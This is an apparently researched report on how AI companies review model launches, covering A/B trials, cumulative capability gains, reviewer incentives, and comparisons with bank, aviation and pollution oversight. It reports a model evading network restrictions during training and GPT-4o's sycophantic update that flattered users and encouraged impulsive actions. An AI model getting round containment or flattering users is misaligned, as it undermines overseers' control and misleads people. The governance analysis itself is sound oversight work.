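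Its regular Risk Reports can't serve this purpose, because a new model could do a lot of work inside the company in the months between reports.

### Tests on a small share of users

Companies often try a new model on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. Meta calls these trials "controlled deployments". A common form is the A/B test, in which one group gets the new version and another keeps the old one so the company can compare them.

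Meta carries out a preliminary risk assessment before such a trial only if the model is "reasonably likely" to be more capable than earlier ones in areas of catastrophic risk. If Meta finds materially higher risk than it had thought, it must add sufficient safeguards before going ahead. It publishes what it learned from the trial in the report that accompanies the full release.

This makes sense for routine trials, because a full review of every new tone of voice would waste the reviewers' time. But for a product with a billion users, a 1% trial would reach 10 million people, who could easily include a few skilled attackers. Outside experts, the group most likely to notice a problem, might not know about the trial.

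The trigger for a preliminary assessment also depends on the model's abilities, not its safeguards. Suppose Meta tests whether users prefer a version that refuses fewer questions. That version would be no more capable in biology, so the trial need not trigger an assessment, but the residual risk could be higher. Meta could close this gap by also requiring an assessment whenever a trial weakens a safeguard.

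OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate rule for A/B tests. It covers "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses that threshold's risks. An A/B test could therefore be covered however few people took part, but it may not need a new review if such a report exists.

### Updates that inherit an old rating

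Meta presumes a model keeps its original risk rating after a "non-material" modification, and requires safeguards at least equivalent to the original ones. The rule covers further training, new tools and new scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks). It applies even when a modification increases the model's abilities in dangerous areas, as long as the increase isn't material.

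Several small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if Meta treated a gain of 10 points on a cyber test as material, a model that scored 50 when Meta reviewed it could gain 4 points in each of five updates. It would then score 70, though no single update was material.

| Invented example | Score | Gain since the last update | Gain since the last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model | 50 | – | – |
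| First update | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Third update | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth update | 70 | 4 | 20 |

Meta can avoid this by measuring each update against the last model it reviewed. It already does something similar for computing power, comparing the increase with the total used for the last version that had a published report. Its test for capabilities is only whether changes "materially increase" them, with no stated starting point.

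OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes significant changes to how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, publishing its weights or adding major features. It also includes smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If the original model fell below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a distilled or further-trained version unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

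The word "unexpectedly" is a problem because OpenAI can't discover an unexpected increase without testing, and it may see little reason to test an update if it expects no increase. Running a short set of automated tests on every update, with a full review only for those that do surprisingly well, would solve most of this problem with few resources.

A review tied to new models would miss changes that involve no new model, such as the setting that switched off the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Outsiders can also find better ways to prompt a model, or build better tools around it, after the company has approved it. OpenAI watches for such techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", and Meta may re-evaluate safeguards periodically. Neither commitment sets a deadline for reviewing an old model again.

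### After something goes wrong

Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident. The update informs the public, but it isn't a decision about whether the model should stay in use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires something closer to a new review. If the company finds reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, it must check the evidence and then reconsider whether the safeguards are sufficient.

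OpenAI responded more strictly to the Hugging Face attack. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that staff then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and that many were still on hold in mid-August. Reviewing workloads one at a time is slow, but it prevents staff from using a safe project to justify restarting a dangerous one.

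OpenAI also introduced a rule for alerts that suggest a model has crossed a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which launch reviews rarely do. When another model got around network restrictions during training in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

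### How much time do reviewers get?

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newer models, compared with months for GPT-4.

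OpenAI responded in 2025 that automation had made testing faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said it had struck "a good balance". The argument about automation is reasonable for automated tests, which can run overnight, but weaker for shorter expert tests, because experts such as biologists can't read faster to keep up with more frequent releases, and some weaknesses emerge only after people have spent weeks with a model.

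Anthropic felt the same pressure in February 2025. Almost a week of extra tests for a possible biological weapons risk slightly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Amodei found the decision painful because of the market, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The decision was difficult even though a week is a short time to study such a risk.

There is less evidence for 2026, and it is mixed. OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. Reviewers may have started on the safeguards earlier, but they had only those 27 days to deal with that finding before the first customers got access. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. That suggests there was time for a longer review, although the delay's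 length doesn't show how much of it reviewers could use.

Both companies have also accepted delays to training and release. The blog Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's latest delay means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and several products shipped that autumn. But it acknowledges that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell whether reviewers got more time with the models that went on sale.

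Better disclosure would settle some of this. Meta promises to report the time and resources spent on evaluations, but readers would also need to know how many days passed between the final version and the approval. OpenAI planned in 2025 to publish its reports alongside each launch, while Meta promises them "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows a report to appear after people have begun using the model. When a report is late, as Anthropic planned for Claude Opus 4.6, outside experts can't object until the model is in use, though the delay doesn't prove that the review was rushed.

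### What a fixed launch date does to the review

Suppose a launch is ten days away and a reviewer thinks the biology tests are too easy. The best way to find out might be a laboratory study with novices, which would take two months. The company would have to postpone the launch after marketing has booked the event and customers have made plans. The reviewer could instead ask for a stricter filter, or for access limited to vetted customers at first, either of which can be done in ten days.

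Most reviewers would probably make the smaller request. It may even be the right one, but they would be choosing it because of the fixed launch date, not the evidence. A fixed date also means that the reviewer has to show that the risk justifies a delay, whereas otherwise the builders would have to show that the model is ready. The reviewer often has to do this without the test results that could show it.

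A company can avoid much of this by announcing the date only after the decision-maker approves the launch. If it has to plan further ahead, it could guarantee reviewers a minimum period with the final model, so that a late model delays the launch.

### When the tested model isn't the one that ships

Late changes to a model cause a related problem, because builders often keep training it while testers work on an earlier checkpoint. Suppose testers receive a version on 1 March and spend three weeks on it with outside experts. Meanwhile, the builders improve the model's coding and teach it to use new tools, finishing on 20 March, five days before launch. Staff have time to repeat the automated tests on the final version but not the three weeks of expert work, so the most thorough evidence is about an earlier version than the one launched.

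The difference between the tested and released versions may be harmless. In April 2025, the Financial Times quoted criticism of OpenAI for testing earlier versions of its models. OpenAI answered that those versions were basically identical to the ones it released. That may well have been true, but a company should support such a claim by comparing the two versions.

Late training can weaken a model's safeguards as well as change its abilities, so staff need to rerun the attacks on the safeguards along with the capability tests. For example, a model trained to be more helpful might know nothing new about viruses but refuse fewer questions about them. Staff could decide in advance how large a difference between the tested and final versions would make the expert results out of date, and repeat the expert work if the difference exceeds that limit. If they set the limit after seeing the scores,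 with the launch five days away, they will accept almost any difference as small enough.

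## Can people from the teams that built a model challenge its launch?

The teams that built a model can challenge its launch, and a company should take their objections very seriously, because they know the model well and usually have something to lose by objecting. Their approval should count for much less, because they want the model to launch and are likely to repeat in a review any mistaken assumption they made while building it. Evidence from pollution auditing, banking and aviation gives some support for consulting builders but leaving the decision to others, although each of these fields differs from AI in important ways.

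### The case for builders as reviewers

Reports leave out much of what a reviewer needs to know. The people who built the model know which training data they removed, which strange behaviour disappeared after a week, and which test worked only on the third run. Suppose a report gives a refusal rate of 98% on dangerous biology questions. The engineer who trained the refusals may know that nearly all the training examples were direct questions in English, and can suggest the attacks most likely to succeed. An outsider might spend weeks looking for the same weakness.

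Builders can also see evidence that the company never publishes, such as failed experiments and internal messages. The aircraft maker Boeing had such evidence about its 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing wasn't required to share this result with the regulator or airlines, and it didn't. A reviewer would have missed the result by relying on Boeing's disclosures, but could have found it with full access inside the company.

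Builders can often fix the faults they find. An outside tester who gets past a classifier has to write up the attack and wait for someone at the company to reproduce it, while the engineer who made the classifier might change it the same afternoon and retest it the next morning. That speed is valuable when a company releases a new model every couple of months.

Builders who review their own work may also feel more responsible for it. If a separate department approves launches, builders may start to treat safety as that department's job and submit anything that might be approved.

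A commenter on the online forum post *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* raises, without fully endorsing it, the further argument that employees may respect a costly decision more if it comes from a colleague who will lose money by it. By this reasoning, they can dismiss an outsider as someone who never wanted the company to succeed, but that is harder to do with a colleague who spent a year training the model.

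The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers the mathematical models that banks use for jobs such as estimating losses and valuing investments. It accepts that a model's developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, which means checking that the model performs as intended. But the guidance calls it "essential" for an independent party to review this work critically and carry out further checks.

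### The case against

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to challenging a launch. The forum post on evaluators' pay argues that nearly everyone at AI companies, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, receives much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. The estimate is rough and has no stated source, but even half that amount would give employees a strong financial interest in the launch.

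Suppose someone who helped build a model owns $3 million in company shares, and a delayed launch would reduce their value by 4%. Objecting would cost that person $120,000. Few people would knowingly release a catastrophic model for that sum, but reviewers rarely face such a clear choice. They usually have to decide whether an ambiguous result justifies another month of tests, and money can influence that judgement even when they are trying to be honest.

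Shares would also lose value after a disaster, which gives shareholders some reason to be careful. That reason is too weak, because they can lose only what their shares are worth, while other people could lose their lives. The gain from a launch also comes within weeks, whereas the disaster may never happen. A builder who thought only about their own finances would therefore accept more risk than the public should.

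Concerns about status and schedules can also discourage a model's builders from challenging its launch. Launching the model helps them get promoted, and if the company cancels it, they may have little to show for a year's work. They often promised the launch date themselves.

Even without these pressures, people tend to believe in their own work. Someone who has spent months on a safeguard will look for an innocent explanation when it fails a test, such as a grading error or an unrealistic attack. These explanations are often correct, so a builder may accept a wrong one too easily.

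The people who build a model also share blind spots. If they all overlooked a route to harm while designing the safeguards, they will probably overlook it during the review too, however the company pays them.

Finally, objecting is hard on the person who does it. The objector delays a project that colleagues have worked on for months, and then has to keep working with them. If the objection turns out to be mistaken, everyone hears about it. Even if it was right, the objector may never be able to prove it, because the harm never happens if the company stops the launch.

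### What reviewers' mistakes cost

A reviewer can mistakenly approve an unsafe model or stop a safe one, and reducing one kind of mistake can increase the other. In an invented example, two reviewers each assess the same 1,000 launches, of which 100 are unsafe. The strict reviewer catches 90% of the unsafe models but stops 20% of the safe ones, while the lenient reviewer catches 50% and stops 5%.

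| Invented figures for 1,000 launches | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models stopped, out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Safe models wrongly stopped, out of 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Models approved | 730 | 905 |
| Unsafe models among those approved | 10 (1.4%) | 50 (5.5%) |
| Wrongly stopped models as a share of all launches | 18% | 4.5% |

The strict reviewer prevents 40 more unsafe launches but wrongly stops 135 more safe ones, or about 3.4 mistaken stops for each extra unsafe launch prevented. Strictness is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe launch does more than 3.4 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. Launching a model that could help someone kill thousands of people easily meets this condition, but launching one that is occasionally rude probably doesn't.

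The answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only one launch in 100 were unsafe, the strict reviewer would mistakenly stop about 37 extra safe launches for each extra unsafe launch it prevented. A company that applied its strictest review to every minor update would lose a lot of time and gain very little safety.

Builders probably resemble the lenient reviewer, since most of the pressures on them favour launching. Of the 95 models that the lenient reviewer stops, 50 (53%) are unsafe, compared with 90 of the 270 (33%) that the strict reviewer stops. A lenient reviewer's objection is therefore stronger evidence that a model is unsafe, but their approval is weaker evidence that it is safe. A company could act on this by letting any builder trigger a full review but not close one.

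Better knowledge can reduce both kinds of mistake. A reviewer who caught 90% of unsafe models and wrongly stopped only 5% of safe ones would leave 1.2% of approved models unsafe and wrongly stop 4.5% of all launches. A reviewer would probably need both independence and much of the builders' knowledge to get close to that accuracy. Builders can supply that knowledge without having a vote, by answering questions and opening their records.

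Nobody knows these rates for real AI launches. A company could estimate some of them by planting known faults in test versions of a model and counting how many its reviewers find.

### Three conditions for effective challenge

In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another bank supervisor said that managing the risk from a model requires "effective challenge", meaning informed and objective criticism that can change the outcome. Reviewers need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them addressed. All three are necessary. For example, managers can ignore a skilled and motivated reviewer who has no influence.

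The table applies these conditions to the people who might review an AI model.

| Possible reviewers | Incentives | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Poor, because their pay and reputation benefit from a launch | Excellent on how the model works, but often weak on subjects such as virology | Considerable over the design, but little over a manager who wants to launch |
| Internal safety staff | Mixed: finding faults is their job, but many own shares and may have built the safeguards | Good, if they can see all the evidence | From advice only, at OpenAI, to approval, at Google DeepMind |
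| Outsiders | Better, unless they hope for another contract | Often excellent in their own subject, but limited by access and time | Usually none over the launch, though publishing can create pressure |

No group does well on all three, so a company has to combine groups. Safety staff with approval power could question the builders and ask outsiders to test particular claims. The combination works only if someone in it does well on all three, or if the people with good incentives can rely on someone else's influence. If all three groups can be overruled, together they still only provide advice.

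Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result of the validation. Meta's review falls short of this because the independent check that the bank supervisors called essential is optional at Meta. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes closer on incentives and competence but lacks influence when leadership disagrees with it.

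In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which requires expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing to effect change. But it is looser in other ways. It ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

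The definition still calls for independence, and the revised text also warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. A defender of Meta's arrangement could still cite the new wording, since a rigorous review by builders might be better than a lazy one by a separate department. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges a review by the organisation chart alone.

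Neither version is a rule for AI companies. The revised text excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The standard is useful as a checklist that supervisors developed over many years, but it assumes that validators can compare a model's forecasts with what later happened. A bank can check last year's predicted loan losses against the actual ones, but an AI company has no such record of catastrophes.

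### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

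The experiment covered 473 plants. In each of two regions, the researchers randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Technical staff from another organisation visited a random 20% of the sites without warning and repeated the measurements.
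- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, so they looked compliant without being suspiciously good. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

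Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Their reports varied with who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. These rules achieved little while plants hired and paid their own auditors. A code of conduct for reviewers at an AI company would probably also achieve little if the launch team still chooses them.

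Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to auditors in other industries.

The comparison with AI is even weaker. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later and should get roughly the same reading, but no instrument measures a model's remaining risk, so a second team could only rerun particular tests and check the reasoning. Random checks also work best with many cases. If a company launched three major models a year and rechecked each with a 20% probability, it would have only about a 49% chance of rechecking at least one in a given year, so it would do better to recheck them all.

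The auditors were also outside firms, so the experiment shows how a financial interest affects reports but doesn't measure what a reviewer gains from having built the thing under review. The auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, which probably explains why more honest reports led to less pollution. Honest reports might change very little if they go to an executive who is free to ignore them.

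Duflo and colleagues also cite a study that is closer to the choice between having a model's builders or other employees review it. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a credit rating agency before the financial crisis, one that rated complex bundles of debt and one that monitored those ratings internally. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This supports using a separate internal team, though the study didn't assign people to teams at random.

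### Risk officers in US banks

Research on banks offers evidence about risk managers' influence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US bank groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were each year. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with finance experience and whether it met more often than average.

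The researchers compared this index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between about 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk managers before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

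The effect is modest, and the risk managers may not account for all of it. A bank that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate these explanations and concluded that growing caution couldn't account for the whole effect, but they regard both as important. They also found that banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk managers more than other banks did afterwards, so a bad experience doesn't automatically lead a company to give its critics more power.

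A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that simply having a risk committee or a chief risk officer did not reduce a bank's risk. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The study used data on 94 banks to compare those that the law forced to change with those that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with those just below. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that the officers increased risk.

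The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because the law required banks to have a risk officer, whereas the earlier index also measured the officer's rank and pay. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the officer or the committee. A bank that appoints someone only because the law requires it may give that person little power. The later study is also better designed to identify cause and effect, so it should reduce confidence that stronger risk managers caused all of the improvement found in the earlier study.

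Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite other researchers who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Those researchers attributed the increase to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. An AI company with an impressive safety group might likewise approve launches that would have worried it before.

The lesson for AI companies is that a reviewer's rank, pay and access to the board matter more than their title. A head of safety who earns a fraction of what the head of product earns, and who isn't told the launch date before it is announced, probably won't stop many launches. But applying evidence from banks to AI companies calls for caution. A bank's share price gives a daily measure of its risk, and its owners bear much of the loss when things go wrong. AI companies have no comparable measure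 of catastrophic risk, and most of the harm would fall on people who don't own shares in them.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation has tried something close to builder review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and the FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check every part itself. The same reasons favour using builders as reviewers. The employees are supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

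A US House committee investigated the arrangement after the two 737 MAX crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors in the committee's report: production pressure, faulty design and performance assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation", and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. Pressure to compete with a new Airbus aircraft led Boeing to cut costs. The committee described the conflicts of interest as "inherent", meaning they came from the arrangement itself and not just from a few people behaving badly.

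Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about potential undue pressure on members of the unit that did this work. The letters suggest that the regulator doubted whether these employees could speak freely, though they aren't findings of guilt.

The FAA's own staff also had trouble challenging decisions. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those experts didn't work for Boeing, so they had good incentives, and they were presumably competent, but they lacked influence over their managers. Moving a review outside the company would therefore not have been enough.

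The crashes are good evidence that review by a builder's own employees can fail under commercial pressure. But they are a single case, which investigators looked at because it went so badly, so they don't show how often such reviews fail. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also notes that staff of the committee's majority party wrote the report.

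Boeing's employees applied detailed public standards and had a legal duty to the regulator. The people who build an AI model apply their employer's own policy and report to its executives, so their position is weaker than the one that failed at Boeing. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, while an airline can't fix a design flaw in flight. This makes the harm from a mistaken approval easier to limit, unless the company has published the weights or the harm happens quickly.

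### Internal audit and other proposals

Researchers in AI governance have suggested borrowing from these older industries. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt the lines-of-defence model. He argues that assigning roles clearly would expose risks nobody currently covers and help the board oversee management.

Schuett argues for the third line in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors, independent of senior management, would look for ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Such a contact point could give Meta's staff a safer way to complain about the Chief AI Officer.

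Auditors would check how the residual-risk review was done rather than repeat it. They might pick five recent launches and ask whether every written objection reached the decision-maker, whether experts tested the version that shipped, and who decided which reviewers to invite. If only its builders had reviewed a high-risk model, the auditors could tell the board directly.

Auditors could also borrow the banks' practice of keeping an inventory of all their models, including those still in development. An AI company's inventory would need to list every way people can access each model and the safeguards on each. Such a list might have shown that Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked classifiers.

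Schuett acknowledges that audits create friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, because few people understand both auditing and the safety of frontier models, and many of those people already work for the AI companies. Companies might also create the required positions and carry on as before, as happened after the Dodd-Frank Act. An audit team would need a budget that the board controls and a head whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone.

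Because an audit comes after the launch, it also can't help a builder who has doubts beforehand. That builder needs a way to pause the launch and protection afterwards. The individual vetoes in OpenAI's proposed training guidelines offer a template for pausing a launch, but the guidelines don't give them to ordinary engineers.

*Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* proposes giving the people who judge risk no shares, so that they would lose much less by recommending a delay. A commenter objected that replacing the shares of 1,000 employees with cash would cost about $600 million a year, and others replied that only a small fraction of employees evaluate risk. At the same rate, doing this for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which the largest AI companies could easily afford.

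A stronger counterargument is that evaluators with shares can show they are serious by giving up money when they object. But this helps only if they object, and the shares make that less likely. Another commenter argued that a company shouldn't need such signals, because it should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. That would be better, but OpenAI and Meta still rely heavily on judgement when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

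To pay evaluators in cash instead of shares, a company would also have to define who its evaluators are. This is easy if it has a standing safety group, but hard at Meta, where the reviewers may be the same researchers who trained the model. Meta could hardly take shares away from its whole research staff, so it would have to either accept the conflict of interest or give the final review to a smaller group. Evaluators without shares would still depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, so a manager who wanted a launch could still put pressure on them.

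## What happened when reviewers objected to a launch?

AI companies have launched some models despite reviewers' doubts and held others back after bad test results. Public accounts usually describe the problem and the outcome but rarely name the person who decided. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the reviewers had real influence or an executive simply agreed with them.

| Case | Who objected, and when | Who decided | What followed |
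|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, India, 2022 | OpenAI reportedly advised against the trial beforehand | Microsoft | The trial went ahead, reportedly without the joint safety board's approval |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers had doubts before release | OpenAI; no person named | OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days |
| Meta's chatbot standards, 2025 | No known objector | Legal, policy and engineering staff approved them | Meta removed passages after Reuters asked about them |
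| Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud, August 2025 | Red-team testers, before launch | Microsoft; no person named | Only selected customers got access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers, during internal tests | OpenAI; no person named | OpenAI shelved the release |
| A Muse model, 2026 | Not public | Meta; no person named | Meta delayed the launch |

Several of these reviews concerned harms less severe than the catastrophes that frontier safety policies cover. They are still useful evidence because the reviewers worked under deadlines similar to those for catastrophic risk reviews, and often for the same managers.

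### A trial that skipped the safety board

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4. But some people in India apparently used GPT-4 in 2022 without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI that year as a governance researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that people had told him Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

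Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Two years later, The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the magazine found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

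If that second-hand report is accurate, Kokotajlo was right about the model. His claim that the board failed to act afterwards rests mainly on his own account. It's unclear what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that they didn't hear about the test at the time. But it also reports that Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of it informally after a board meeting where Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it.

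OpenAI may have objected more than once. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, a Business Standard article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a Bing chatbot based on the unreleased model. OpenAI was becoming a competitor to Bing, so it had both commercial and safety reasons to want a delay.

Bypassing a review is worse than overruling it in one respect. An overruled reviewer has at least seen the evidence and recorded an objection, and the decision-maker has to take responsibility for rejecting it. The joint board apparently learned of the trial only after the model had reached users. The board relied on Microsoft to submit the model for review, and a partner in a hurry could skip that step. OpenAI could have prevented this by withholding the model from Microsoft's live products until the board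 had approved it.

### When users liked the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

OpenAI checked each update in several ways. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with the model's personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers they preferred and how they used the model.

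OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results from users, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

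The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often enjoy flattery and would tend to approve of a more flattering model. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. The company then used the same kind of clicks to judge the result, so training and testing shared a bias that only the human testers were in a position to notice.

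The testers' objection was weak. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A company that withheld every update that a few testers found odd would release very little. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this update was urgent, so it could have waited a week while staff asked the testers what felt wrong and wrote a test for it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had used the model.

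The harm spread quickly because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number at 500 million a week. The company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

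OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

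The first change matters most for reviewers, because "this feels wrong" can now be a reason to stop a launch. Before then, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and for hallucination (when a model makes things up) mainly to track progress. But the promise doesn't specify who may block a launch on those grounds, or whether a manager can overrule that person. A tester with a vague worry still has to persuade someone more senior, possibly the day before a release.

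### Many signatures and no known objection

Meta's rules for its chatbots passed through several departments without anyone stopping them. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that described acceptable answers and allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

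Nobody outside Meta knows whether any of these reviewers objected to the passage. They may have read and accepted it, or approved a very long document without reading every example. Either would be a failure of the review. That failure is relevant beyond flirtatious chatbots because Meta's framework for frontier models relies on much the same mix of legal, policy and engineering staff.

Having more reviewers can make each of them less careful. A lawyer may check whether a rule exposes the company to lawsuits, while an engineer checks whether software can apply it. Each may assume that somebody else has checked whether the rule is right. Once five departments have approved a document, reviewers in the sixth have to be very sure of themselves to refuse. Meta could reduce this problem by having every reviewer record what they checked and assigning one to argue against approval.

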